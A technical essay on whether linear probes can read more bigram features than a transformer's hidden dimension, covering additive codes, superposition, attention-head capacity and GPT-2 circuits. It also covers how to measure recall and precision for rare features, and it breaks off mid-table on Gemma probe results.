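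because both sides contain the same four name vectors. If the two players score above a threshold, at least one of the swapped names must do so too. A model that represents "plays basketball" correctly for all four names has to do something non-linear first. An evaluation on ordinary text could easily miss the problem, because swapped names seldom occur there.

Even for a single pair, the score only roughly approximates the ideal values of 1 for the pair and 0 for everything else. In an additive code, the score with both tokens plus the score with neither equals the sum of the two scores with only one token. The ideal values break this rule by 1, so at least one of the four scores must be wrong by 1/4 or more. Halving the summed score and subtracting 1/4 keeps every error to exactly 1/4, with scores of 0.75 for the pair, 0.25 for hard negatives and −0.25 for the rest.

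Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, distinguish these two standards. A feature is *weakly linearly represented* if a threshold on some linear score separates its positive and negative examples. It is *ε-linearly represented* if some linear score is always within ε of 1 when the feature is present and within ε of 0 when it is absent. An additive code meets the weak standard for every pair, but cannot get ε below 1/4. The stricter standard matters for later computation. The paper proves that two features can each be weakly linearly represented while no MLP layer can make their combination so, because the gap between positives and negatives may be arbitrarily small.

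### Two checks for a pair-specific signal

The additive-code argument suggests two ways to check whether a hidden state contains more than the separate tokens.

One test compares the trained bigram probe with a probe assembled from two single-token probes. A researcher trains one probe for "the previous token is *social*" and another for "the current token is *security*", then combines their scores by fitting only a weight for each and a threshold. If the bigram probe does no better than this combination on hard negatives, it gives no evidence of a pair-specific signal. If it does better, the result is harder to interpret, because its 769 parameters might let it cancel interference from whatever tends to surround the phrase. The bigram probe might also do worse because a rare phrase provides far fewer training examples than either of its words.

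The other check removes the additive part. A researcher fits one vector for each previous token and one for each current token, so that their sum best approximates the hidden states across a large amount of text. She then subtracts this sum from each hidden state and trains a bigram probe on the remainder. If the code is additive, the remainder contains only noise and other features, so the probe should fail on hard negatives. The fit should exclude the bigram being tested, because otherwise the token vectors could absorb some of any pair-specific signal. This is difficult for pairs like "Hong Kong" because "Kong" seldom follows anything else.

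Rescaling and attention could also produce a signal in the remainder, even without a bigram feature. Each layer rescales its input according to the length of the whole vector, which depends on both tokens. An attention head may copy more of the previous token for some pairs than for others.

A Google DeepMind team applied related tests to Pythia 2.8B, an openly released language model, while studying how it looks up an athlete's sport from a two-token name. They reduced this part of the model to five MLP layers (2 to 6), which produced the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. The input to these layers is the sum of a vector for the surname and a vector for the first name, which attention heads in the first two layers supply.

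To measure how far the layers depart from this code, the team swapped the first names of pairs of athletes and compared the sums on the two sides of the equation above. On a scale where 0% means fully additive and 100% means no additive structure, the outputs of most MLP layers scored 60–70%. The hidden states, which also contain the original name vectors, rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6. So these states contain pair-specific signals, but they also keep a large additive part that a probe can use.

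The team also defined a *non-linear excess* for a single quantity, such as the activation of one neuron. It is the quantity's average when both tokens are present, minus its average with only the first, minus its average with only the second, plus its average with neither. The excess is 0 if the quantity is additive, 1 if the quantity is 1 when both tokens are present and otherwise 0, and −1 if the quantity is 1 when at least one token is present and otherwise 0. A researcher could also calculate the excess for a bigram probe's score.

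### Neurons as AND gates

A neuron can compute a pair-specific feature once an attention head has brought in the previous token. Suppose its input weights give it 1 for "previous token is *social*" and 1 for "current token is *security*", and it subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The result is 1 if both tokens are present and 0 otherwise, so the neuron is an AND gate. Its output weights can then add a new direction for "social security" to the hidden state. Knittel and colleagues point out that the same input weights can implement an OR gate if the neuron subtracts less, since one token is then enough to activate it.

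Knittel and colleagues also examined which tokens the first-layer neurons of GPT-2 Small respond to. They tried to reproduce each neuron's input weights by adding up token embeddings, and reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 for more than 80% of the neurons. One neuron matched a sum of mostly male first names, with a similarity of 0.69, and another matched a sum of verbs such as "remarked" and "complained". The similarities alone are weak evidence, because even if the 50,257 embeddings were random, adding up the 40 that best match any given direction in 768 dimensions would produce a similarity of about 0.6. The lists of related words are more convincing, and suggest that a typical neuron responds to many tokens.

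With one neuron for each pair, an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small could handle only 3,072 pairs, and all twelve layers together 36,864. To handle more, the model has to use the same neurons in several gates.

### More gates than neurons

Hänni and colleagues showed how a layer can compute more ANDs than it has neurons, which they call *computation in superposition*. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the input features and subtracts 1, so it activates when at least two features in its subset are present. A probe reads the AND of two features by averaging the neurons that connect to both.

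If each of 3,072 neurons connects to any given feature independently with a probability of 10%, about 31 neurons will connect to both "previous token is *social*" and "current token is *security*".

- At "social security", all 31 neurons output 1, so the average is 1.
- At "social media", only the neurons that also connect to "current token is *media*" activate. That is about 3 of the 31, so the average is 0.1.
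- At an unrelated pair, a neuron activates only if it happens to connect to both of those tokens as well. The chance of this is 1%, so the average is about 0.01.

These errors are well below the 0.25 that an additive code cannot avoid. With 1,000 tokens in each position, the 3,072 neurons would provide a million pair features. Some pairs would share fewer neurons and have larger errors, and the errors would also grow if more features were present at once.

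The example assumes that each of the 2,000 token features has its own input coordinate. If the inputs are instead in superposition in 768 dimensions, each neuron must sum about 200 overlapping directions. The overlap of that sum with an unrelated feature has a standard deviation of about 0.5, which is enough to make many neurons activate by mistake.

Hänni and colleagues analyze both cases for m input features, with a fixed error and a fixed number of features present at a time. With separate inputs, the number of neurons only has to grow as a power of log m. With inputs in superposition, it has to grow roughly as √m, according to their theorem (the abstract gives the larger figure of m^(2/3)). Both are far below the roughly m²/2 neurons that separate gates would need. A deep network built from such layers also needs additional layers to correct the accumulated errors.

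These results describe what happens as m becomes very large and guarantee little at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues note that the bound for separate inputs contains the eighth power of log m, which is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. Hänni and colleagues list assumptions that may not hold in language models, including that features are either present or absent and that few are present at once.

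A linear probe can even read the ANDs from a layer with random weights. Suppose the weights are drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero and the neurons have no bias. For any two features, divide the neurons into those whose two input weights have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. If both features are present, weights with the same sign reinforce each other, so the average output is 0.80 in the first group and 0.33 in the second (for weights with a standard deviation of 1). If only one feature is present, the other weight has no effect, so both groups average 0.40. The difference between the group averages is therefore a linear score for the AND. Hänni and colleagues prove that its error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of neurons. A pair-specific signal after an MLP layer therefore doesn't show that training put it there.

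A model may need only some of the possible pairs, each with its own output. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied networks whose weights can be set to compute any chosen list of ANDs in any order. Specifying the order of a million outputs takes about 18.5 million bits. An MLP layer of GPT-2 Small has 4.7 million weights, so each would have to store about four bits. More generally, as Shi and colleagues summarize the result, a network with a fixed number of layers of width w can compute at most about w²/log w such outputs. This is more than w, but far fewer than the exponential number of features that w dimensions can store. This limit doesn't conflict with the much smaller networks of Hänni and colleagues, because those compute one fixed set of ANDs. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to their limit when at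 most two features are present.

Experiments on small networks have given mixed results on whether ordinary training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues review a series of these experiments, which began when Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network had a lower error than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the task unintentionally included a linear mixing of the features, and that the advantage disappeared when this mixing was removed.

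Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and changed how training penalized errors. When they penalized the square of each error, the network still handled half of the features and dropped the others. When they penalized the fourth power, which punishes large errors more heavily, it learned a shared code in which each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. In every pair of features they tested, moving one feature's activation pattern onto the other's neurons changed the output to the second feature. So training can find computation in superposition, but whether it does depends on the objective. Language models train on a different objective from either of these, so the experiments don't settle whether they compute in superposition.

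### Do memorized facts require it?

Some researchers think that language models must compute in superposition to memorize facts. GPT-2 has learned facts about both Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps. The hidden state at "Michael" can't hold all the learned facts about every Michael, because only a limited number of features can be present at once. The model therefore has to retrieve the relevant facts when the surname appears, which takes an AND of the two names and perhaps a word like "sport". If the model has memorized more facts than it has neurons, it must have more AND gates than neurons.

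The argument makes it plausible that neurons are shared, but it assumes that each fact has its own gate. A layer that maps 1,500 athletes to three sports only has to get three outputs right, so it doesn't need a separate readable feature for each name. Adler and Shavit likewise treat memorization and computing ANDs as different problems, and they note that known lower bounds for memorization don't directly apply to their problem.

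Google DeepMind's team tested the simplest version of the idea, in which neurons in layers 2 to 6 act as AND gates on the raw name tokens and each gate adds everything the model knows about a person. The evidence went against it in three ways:

- The layers depended on one another. Cutting the connections between them reduced accuracy, especially the connections from layer 2.
- Different facts about the same person used different neurons. The team found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan and removed neurons one at a time. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another.
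- Most of the AND happened earlier. For neurons with a strong direct effect on the answer, the neuron's own activation function accounted for a median of only 23% of its non-linear excess.

Alternatively, the early layers might scramble each pair of names into a nearly random vector, unrelated to the vectors for other people with the same first name or surname. Later layers could then look up the sport from that vector. The team calls this *hash and lookup*. A randomly initialized layer might scramble the names well enough, so the facts would be stored in the lookup layers. The strict version of this hypothesis also failed, because the early layers produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, and a linear probe for the sport improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Pure scrambling should leave the probe at chance until the lookup begins. The team thought a looser version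 might be right but found it very hard to test.

*MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Hazy Research, 2026) offers another account of memorization. It calculates the weights of a fact-storing MLP directly from a formula, without training, and presents this as an explanation of how language models can store facts at the best rate information theory allows. The paper describes its approach as "constructive, rather than mechanistic". It shows one way weights could hold the facts, but trained models may use another.

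This is all consistent with computation in superposition in the broad sense that many facts share neurons. But memorization alone doesn't show that every pair the model knows has its own readable feature.

### How many pairs can one attention head check?

In the calculations so far, the MLP layer computes the AND, but an attention head can also test for pairs. For each position, the head scores that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The score between an earlier position with hidden state g and the current position with hidden state h has the form gᵀWh, where W is a matrix.

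To make the score high for one pair of tokens, W can be the outer product of the two token directions, which is the matrix of all products of a coordinate from one and a coordinate from the other. The score is then 1 if the earlier position has the first token and the current position has the second. To check a list of pairs, W can be the sum of their matrices. However, the rank of W can be no higher than the head's internal width, d_head, which is 64 in GPT-2 Small, so the head could check only about 64 unrelated pairs without errors.

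It can check far more if small errors are acceptable. Suppose that the token directions are random and that a random projection squeezes one side of each table into 64 dimensions. An absent pair on the list then contributes an error that is the product of two overlaps, one of about 1/√d and the other of about 1/√d_head. With B pairs on the list, the combined error is about

√(B/(d_head × d)).

The error becomes as large as the signal when B reaches d_head × d, which is 64 × 768 = 49,152 for GPT-2 Small. Keeping the error down to 0.2 limits the list to about 2,000 pairs. Each token can also appear in at most about 64 pairs before the head begins to fail to distinguish pairs that share a token. Lists with a simple structure can be much longer. For example, a single matrix close to the identity can match every token with earlier copies of itself.

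### Known bigrams in GPT-2 Small

Two forum posts describe a circuit in GPT-2 Small that uses an attention head in this way to distinguish familiar bigrams from unfamiliar ones. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) had used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model recognizes a person or thing. This work inspired the posts' search for the parts of a model that compute such a signal.

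The later post, *localising recognition*, started from five known pairs ("George Bush", "hot dog", "Social Security", "real estate" and "Air Force") and five unknown ones ("Shark car", "Hot cat", "Arctic vine", "Time swing" and "Bottle Loop"). It used three pairs of each kind for the search and two for testing. In the first MLP layer, only neuron 2946 had positive activations on the known pairs and stayed below 0.05 on the unknown ones. The earlier post, *Enumerating objects a model “knows” using entity-detection features*, reported several such neurons and a typical activation of around 2 for neuron 2946 on known bigrams.

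Such a small sample can't establish much. If neurons each activated on a random 10% of pairs, about two of the layer's 3,072 neurons would activate on all three known pairs and none of the three unknown ones. The better evidence comes from tracing the neuron's input and using the result to predict new pairs.

Most of the neuron's ability to distinguish the pairs came from attention head 7 in the same layer, which looks at recent tokens. On known pairs, the head put almost all of its weight on the previous token. On unknown pairs, it spread the weight over about five tokens. The proposed circuit has three parts:

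1. The direct path from the current token to the neuron indicates whether that token often comes second in a bigram, like "Security".
2. Head 7 compares the current token with the previous one. If they match, it concentrates on the previous token.
3. What the head copies from the previous token indicates whether that token often comes first in a bigram, like "Social".

If the pair doesn't match, the head averages over several tokens. Many of these are filler words, which lower the neuron's input. A text containing only words like "Social" and "Air" should therefore fool the circuit, as the later post points out.

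In this circuit, the code is already not purely additive after the first attention layer, because how much of the previous token head 7 copies depends on the current token. But the neuron responds to both "Air Force" and "hot dog", so a probe for a specific phrase would still need information about the individual tokens or some other pair-specific signal.

To test the explanation, the author calculated from the model's weights which other pairs should activate the neuron. The earlier version of this search started with all 2.5 billion pairs in the vocabulary and kept those that scored far above average on head 7. About a million pairs remained, roughly twenty times the rough capacity of 49,152 for one head. The search then estimated the neuron's input for each remaining pair and kept the pairs with the highest estimates. The later version ran in under a second on a modest GPU.

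Both searches found many real phrases that weren't among the starting examples, including "Tampa Bay", "fossil fuels", "Industrial Revolution" and "steering wheel". They also returned mistakes such as "facial clock", "electrical flowers" and "Capitol dioxide". The earlier post informally estimates that at least half of the results were real, which is much better than chance, since hardly any of the 2.5 billion possible pairs are familiar phrases. The posts don't measure how many familiar bigrams the searches missed.

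The mistakes fit the proposed circuit. For a famous surname, the search typically found about five first names that didn't belong to it. According to the author, a head of rank 64 can't separate all the names, and first names in general raise the neuron's input. Training would do little to correct an error like "Pope Anna" if the pair almost never occurs in text. Other results are longer names with the middle missing, such as "Madison Garden", "Salt City" and "Call Duty". A head that looks back over several tokens would learn to match these pairs too, even though they aren't bigrams.

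The later post suggests that the neuron helps the model ignore interference from unfamiliar pairs. Neither post tested this by switching off the neuron and checking whether the model's predictions changed.

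## How should recall and precision be measured for thousands of rare features?

Most features are absent at most positions, so a probe can be right at 99.9% of positions and still be wrong almost every time it predicts that a feature is present. A claim to have detected more than 768 features therefore means little unless we know which score counted as detection, what text the researchers tested on, and how they chose the features.

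### Recall, precision and F1

A probe's results on a labelled text fall into four groups:

| | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Not flagged | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

If TP, FP, FN and TN stand for the number of positions in each group, then

- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true occurrences that the probe flags,
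- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are correct,
- false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of absences that the probe flags by mistake.

Recall ignores false flags, and precision ignores missed occurrences. A probe that flags every position has a recall of 100%, and one that flags only its single most certain case may well have a precision of 100%. The F1 score combines the two:

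F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

With a recall of 100% and a precision of 1%, F1 is only 2%. But F1 doesn't show whether recall or precision is low, and knowing which can help explain what went wrong. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, high recall with low precision can mean that a neuron responds to something broader than the label, while low recall with high precision can mean that it responds to something narrower. One neuron in Pythia 6.9B activated on every passive verb, but also on neighboring prepositions. Another activated on most verbs but not on passive ones.

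Accuracy, the share of positions that a probe classifies correctly, is nearly useless for rare features. If a bigram occurs once in 100,000 tokens, a probe that never flags it is 99.999% accurate.

### The arithmetic of base rates

When feature directions are random in 768 dimensions and 30 features are present at a time, interference gives each probe a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%. With 10,000 features, the probes at a typical position flag nearly all of the 30 that are present, but they also flag about 57 of the 9,970 that are absent. Recall is over 99%, but precision is only 34%.

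A balanced test, with 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives for each feature, would hide this. The same probe would make about 995 correct flags and 6 false ones, for a precision of 99%.

Raising the threshold helps a lot in this example:

| Threshold | Recall | False flags per position | Precision | Precision on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.5% | 57 | 34% | 99.4% |
| 0.6 | 98% | 12 | 71% | 99.9% |
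| 0.7 | 94% | 2 | 93% | 99.98% |
| 0.8 | 85% | 0.3 | 99% | 99.997% |

A threshold of 0.7 misses 6% of true occurrences but removes 55 of the 57 false flags. A researcher who looked only at the balanced test would see little reason to prefer this threshold.

In general, if a feature has base rate π and its probe has recall R and false-alarm rate F, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

If a bigram occurs once in 100,000 tokens, a probe with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 100 false flags for every true occurrence, so its precision is at most 1%. To reach 90% precision with 90% recall, the probe would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a million.

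A bigram that occurs once in 100,000 tokens is still a fairly common phrase. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 30.9 million different phrase bigrams in a sample of a billion tokens, and kept the 11,614 that had at least 3,000 occurrences and enough negative examples. A once-in-100,000 bigram would appear 10,000 times in that sample, well above their minimum.

Their test sets include equal numbers of positives and hard negatives, which contain one of the two tokens but not the other. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used 2,000 positives and 8,000 hard negatives for each phrase. Precision measured on test sets like these doesn't apply to ordinary text.

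A researcher can estimate a probe's precision on ordinary text by measuring its false-alarm rate for each kind of negative and weighting each rate by how often that kind occurs. For example, the probe for "social security" on an additive code in 768 dimensions misses 4% of positives and flags 4% of hard negatives. Its precision is 96% on a test with equal numbers of each. If ordinary text has 50 hard negatives for every "social security", the probe raises two false alarms for each true occurrence, and its precision falls to about a third.

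The conversion requires enough negatives to measure very small false-alarm rates. If a probe flags none of n negatives, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 3/n, because at that rate the chance of no false flags is e⁻³, or about 5%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million therefore takes three million negatives.

Typical probing datasets are much smaller. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probing methods on 113 tasks with an average of 1,945 test examples. Its experiments on unequal classes went down to 5% positives, 5,000 times the base rate of our bigram. This was reasonable for comparing methods, but a probe that flags none of 1,000 negatives could still produce 300 false flags for each true occurrence of the bigram.

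Small samples can also miss an entire category of false positives. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95 when the negatives were mostly random tokens. In a raw count, fewer than half of the neuron's activations were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which were too rare among the random tokens to affect the score.

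The best remedy is to run the probes over ordinary text and count every flag. This takes little compute, since 1,000 probes need 768,000 multiplications per token, about 1% of what the layers of GPT-2 Small need.

### AUC and average precision

Kantamneni and colleagues used AUC (the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative) because it doesn't depend on a threshold. It also doesn't depend on the base rate, so a probe for a rare feature can have a high AUC but low precision. In the example with 10,000 features, AUC is above 0.999, but precision at a threshold of 0.5 is 34%.

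Multiplying an AUC's distance from 1 by the number of negatives in a sample of ordinary text gives the average number of negatives that score above a true occurrence. For the bigram that occurs once in 100,000 tokens, an AUC of 0.9999 means that an average of ten negatives per 100,000 tokens outscore each occurrence.

*Average precision* depends on the base rate. The researcher sorts all positions by score, calculates the precision of the list down to each true occurrence, and averages these values. Suppose a text of 1,000 positions has three true occurrences, ranked 1st, 2nd and 10th. The precision at those points is 1, 1 and 3/10, so average precision is 0.77, while AUC is 0.998. With ten times as many negatives of the same kinds, AUC would stay at 0.998, but average precision would drop to about 0.68. Average precision is therefore informative only on text with realistic base rates.

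Both scores measure ranking, and neither shows whether a threshold chosen in advance would work on new text.

### Choosing a threshold

A researcher should choose the threshold on validation text, which she doesn't use to fit the probes or report their final scores. Logistic regression sets a threshold during training, but if she trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives, that threshold is far too low for ordinary text. For a bigram that occurs once in 100,000 tokens, she can correct for this by subtracting ln(99,999), or about 11.5, from the score. This correction assumes that the training negatives resemble those in ordinary text, so it's a starting point for the search on validation text.

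The validation text has to be large. Suppose the researcher sets the threshold just above the highest score among 100,000 validation negatives, so that the probe makes no false flags on the validation text. Each new negative still has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring higher than all of those, so in new text she should expect about one false flag for each true occurrence of the bigram. Precision would fall from 100% to around 50%.

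The same caution applies to every other choice, including the layer and the strength of any penalty on the weights. Kantamneni and colleagues chose each probe's penalty by validation AUC, and they warn that picking the best of many probes by test score can make a method look better than it is. Shabalin and Piotrowski used validation data to choose the layer for each bigram. But on a separate set of 113 general tasks, they chose the layer with the highest test AUC for each task, which inflates those scores somewhat.

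### Averages and the worst features

Pooled recall is the fraction of all feature occurrences that the probes catch, while average recall is the mean of the recalls for each feature. Suppose 100 common features occur 1,000 times each in the test text, and 900 rare ones occur ten times each. If the probes catch 99% of the common occurrences and 20% of the rare ones, pooled recall is 92%, even though only 100 of the 1,000 probes work well. Average recall is 28%. Pooled precision can instead be misleadingly low, because one bad probe with a huge number of false positives can lower it even when a thousand other probes are good.

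Even a high average over features doesn't show that probes can detect more than d of them. Suppose a model with 768 dimensions gave each of 768 features its own direction, all at right angles, and represented 232 others only weakly. If probes had a recall of 100% on the first group and 57% on the second, average recall over all 1,000 features would be 90%. But this wouldn't be good evidence that more than 768 probes work, because the other 232 work badly. Researchers should therefore report how many features pass a fixed standard, along with the scores of the worst ones.

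Some probes will pass by luck if each feature has only a few test examples. If 1,000 probes with a true recall of 70% were each tested on ten occurrences of their feature, about 150 would catch at least nine and so appear to have a recall of 90% or more. With 100 occurrences each, almost none would appear to have a recall that high. A probe that catches 97 out of 100 occurrences very likely has a true recall above 92%.

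### Separating random labels

A probe can fit its training examples perfectly even if the labels are meaningless. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how often this happens. His result applies to points in *general position*. For hidden states with 768 dimensions, this means no 769 of them lie on one flat boundary.

Let L(N, n) be the number of ways to label N points that a linear classifier with n adjustable numbers can reproduce. For a probe on GPT-2 Small, n is 769. Now add one more point. Every labelling that worked for the old points extends to at least one labelling of the larger set. It extends to two if the boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one adjustable number, so

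L(N + 1, n) = L(N, n) + L(N, n − 1).

The share of all 2ᴺ labellings that the classifier can reproduce equals the chance of getting fewer than n heads in N − 1 fair coin tosses. When N = n, there are only n − 1 tosses, so the chance is 100%. When N = 2n, there are 2n − 1 tosses, and by symmetry the chance is half.

A linear probe on GPT-2 Small can separate any labelling of 769 hidden states in general position and half of all labellings of 1,538. The share it can separate falls sharply around 1,538 states, from 99.99% at 1,400 to about 0.004% at 1,700.

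A perfect score on 1,000 training examples is therefore not evidence that a feature is readable. Cover also calculated how often a new point is ambiguous, meaning that some boundaries that fit the training examples put it on one side and some on the other. With random labels, almost every new point is ambiguous when there are twice as many examples as adjustable numbers, and about one in nine still is when there are ten times as many. Real features are usually easier because their positives tend to cluster, which Cover's calculation leaves out.

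Probes restricted to a few neurons have fewer parameters, but searching for the best neurons adds flexibility. Xu, Ohzeki and Kabashima (2025), in *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection*, calculated that choosing the best subset of inputs lets a classifier separate more random points than Cover's limit for a fixed subset of that size. For example, with five positives and five negatives labelled at random, a single neuron's activations separate the two groups with a probability of 2/252, or 0.8%. Among the 3,072 neurons in one MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, about 24 would do so by chance.

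### Rare bigrams and overfitting

Cover's limit of two points per adjustable number assumes that each label is a coin toss. Rare labels are much easier to separate by chance. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, derived the limit for other proportions, assuming normally distributed data. When 10% of the labels are positive, it is about 3.9 points per dimension. Their formula gives the following limits for 768 dimensions:

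| Share of positives | Examples a probe can separate by chance | Positives among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,500 | 770 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 300 |
| 1% | 15,000 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 91,000 | 90 |

Adding negatives does little to prevent overfitting when positives are scarce. A researcher with 80 examples of a bigram could add 80,000 random negatives, and a probe would probably separate the two groups perfectly even if the labels were assigned at random.

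When a boundary separates the training examples, ordinary logistic regression has no best solution. Doubling all the weights improves the fit, so the weights grow without limit. The usual remedy is *regularization*, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. With a very strong penalty, the weight vector points along the difference between the average positive and the average negative. The probe then overfits much less, but it can't cancel interference from particular features. Testing several penalty strengths on the validation text can identify which works best.

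A chance fit fails on new text, so overfitting doesn't inflate scores on held-out data. It can lower them, however. If a probe for a rare bigram does badly, the cause may be a shortage of positives in training, and the same feature might be easy to read with more examples. (Control tasks, in which researchers assign arbitrary labels, measure how much a probe can memorize.)

Held-out scores are reliable only if the held-out text is new. Phrases like "social security" tend to recur within an article, and the hidden states at those positions reflect the article's topic and style. If researchers split the data by token, occurrences from one article can end up in both the training and test sets, and a probe can score well partly by using cues specific to that article. They should instead assign whole documents to one set or the other, after removing near-copies of the same page. It also helps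 to count the documents that contain each bigram, because 100 occurrences from five articles provide much less information than 100 from separate articles.

Recent probing experiments use similar precautions. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) trained probes on 20 positions from each of 1,000 prompts and tested them on 1,000 separate prompts. It repeated this eight times with new prompts and reported how much the results varied. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct, and kept all answers to the same question in the same cross-validation fold.

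### Which features to count

The way bigrams are chosen can make a test much easier. Shabalin and Piotrowski ranked their 11,614 candidate pairs by the logarithm of how often each pair occurs relative to what the frequencies of its two words would predict, and kept the top 1,500. Every selected pair was at least dozens of times more common than chance. In some strongly associated pairs, one word nearly determines the other. If 95% of the occurrences of "Kong" follow "Hong", a probe for "Hong Kong" that detects only "Kong" will have a precision of 95% in ordinary text.

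*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* started with the thousand most common pairs of words and kept only those in which each word appeared with the other less than 30% of the time, so a probe that detected only the second word would have a precision below 30%. The researchers chose the final 21 pairs by hand, looking for phrases like "social security" that mean something different from their separate words.

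Neither set is representative of the millions of bigrams in real text, which would be a serious problem for estimating how many features a model makes readable in total. But showing that more than d features are detectable only requires enough examples, and a researcher may look for them among frequent, easy pairs. However, she can't choose pairs by their test scores and then report the same scores as evidence.

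A bigger problem is that it's easy to generate thousands of features from a few. Suppose there are ten tokens, and a probe for each can detect when it is the current token. These tokens form 1,023 possible groups, such as "the current token is *cat*, *dog* or *horse*". A probe can detect a group by adding up the weight vectors for its members, so ten directions are enough for 1,023 working probes. In a table of labels with one column per group, every column is a sum of some of the ten single-token columns, so the table has rank 10. A meaningful count should require the table's rank to exceed d, the dimension of the hidden states.

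The rank test isn't enough for bigrams. All 784 ordered pairs of 28 tokens pass it, since at most one pair is present at each position and no column is a sum of others. But an additive code can support probes for all of them with 56 directions. The solution is to choose pairs that share no tokens. For 769 such pairs, an additive code would need 1,538 token directions, twice the number of dimensions. The count would then show that the hidden states make more than d features readable, whether or not the model computes anything about the pairs.

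Bigrams are also a favorable case because two different bigrams can never end at the same position. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* argues that interference between features that occur at the same time is much harder for a model to handle than interference between features that occur at different times. Detecting a thousand bigrams would therefore not show that a probe could read a thousand features that often occur together.

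Finally, all the probes have to read the same d numbers. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best of the first six layers for each bigram, which suited their purpose, but a count of features from six layers would have to exceed 6d to show the same thing as a count above d from one layer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* joined hidden states of 2,048 numbers from several stages of the computation into longer vectors, so d for probes on those vectors is 24,576.

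### A protocol for counting

The following procedure would make "more than d features detected" a meaningful result:

1. Choose one model and one layer, and write down the list of features before training any probes. The list should be well above d, and the table of labels should have a rank above d. For bigrams, use pairs that share no tokens.
2. Divide the text into training, validation and test sets by document, after removing near-copies. Each feature should have at least 100 occurrences in the test set, from as many documents as possible. For a bigram that occurs once in 100,000 tokens, this takes about ten million tokens of test text.
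3. Train each probe on both random and hard negatives, with regularization. Choose the penalty and the threshold on the validation set.
4. Run every probe once over the whole test set, with all features at their natural frequencies, and count the true and false flags.
5. Count a feature as detected only if the results show with 95% confidence that its recall and precision are both above a standard fixed in advance, such as 90%.
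6. Allow for lucky passes. With 1,000 features, up to 50 could pass on average without meeting the standard, so for 768 dimensions the count should be above 818.
7. Report the full distribution of recall and precision, including the worst features, and how many of the listed features are present at a typical position.

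## How many features have probes detected in trained transformers?

No published experiment appears to have trained more than d bigram probes on one layer's hidden states and measured their recall and precision on ordinary text. Most experiments with labelled features have used fewer features than the model has dimensions. The main exception is token identity, where researchers have trained probes with 32,000 and 128,000 outputs on hidden states with 4,096 dimensions. Sparse autoencoders and similar networks also contain far more detectors than the hidden state has dimensions, but few of them have a label that anyone has tested for recall and precision.

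### 157 features in Pythia models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* tested seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for 157 features. These fell into ten groups, including parts of speech, programming languages, athletes' sports and the 21 compound words. The models' hidden dimensions range from 512 to 4,096, so there were always fewer tested features than dimensions.

The probes read MLP neurons instead of hidden states, and most could use only 1 to 256 neurons. This limit helped the researchers identify which neurons respond to a feature, but a restricted probe can miss features that an ordinary one would detect. For example, probes needed about 1,000 neurons to tell true statements from false ones with 90% accuracy.

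The paper's examples for compound words come from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B, which has 2,048-dimensional hidden states and 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer. The neurons that responded to these phrases all had higher recall than precision. In larger models, probes needed about the same number of neurons to detect these phrases but fewer to detect facts about people.

The researchers did not try to find more features than neurons, although they wrote that conclusively showing superposition would require it. They argued that large models must have more features than neurons. For example, GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and has probably learned about more people than that. This is plausible, but the number of people in a model's training data is not the number of features that probes can detect.

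They also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. A neuron that detects rare combinations should have large input weights and a strongly negative bias, so that it stays off unless several inputs occur together. This pattern was much stronger in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest. It suggests that many features share neurons in the early layers, but it doesn't show how many do.

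### 1,500 bigrams in Gemma and Qwen models

Shabalin and Piotrowski built their set of 1,500 bigrams because of how neurons compared with the units of *transcoders* on these same compound words. Transcoder units consistently did better on them, though neurons did at least as well on most tasks. Transcoders are networks that learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input with a few active units out of a large set.

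Each of the 1,500 bigrams has 3,200 examples: 1,600 positives, 800 hard negatives with only the first word, and 800 with only the second. Scores on this balanced set don't measure precision on ordinary text. The probes read MLP neurons or transcoder units in the first six layers, not raw hidden states. Each probe used either the best unit or the best eight. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest mean AUC among the six layers.

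| Model | Hidden dimension | What the probe read | AUC, one unit | AUC, eight units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | MLP neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | transcoder units | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 |
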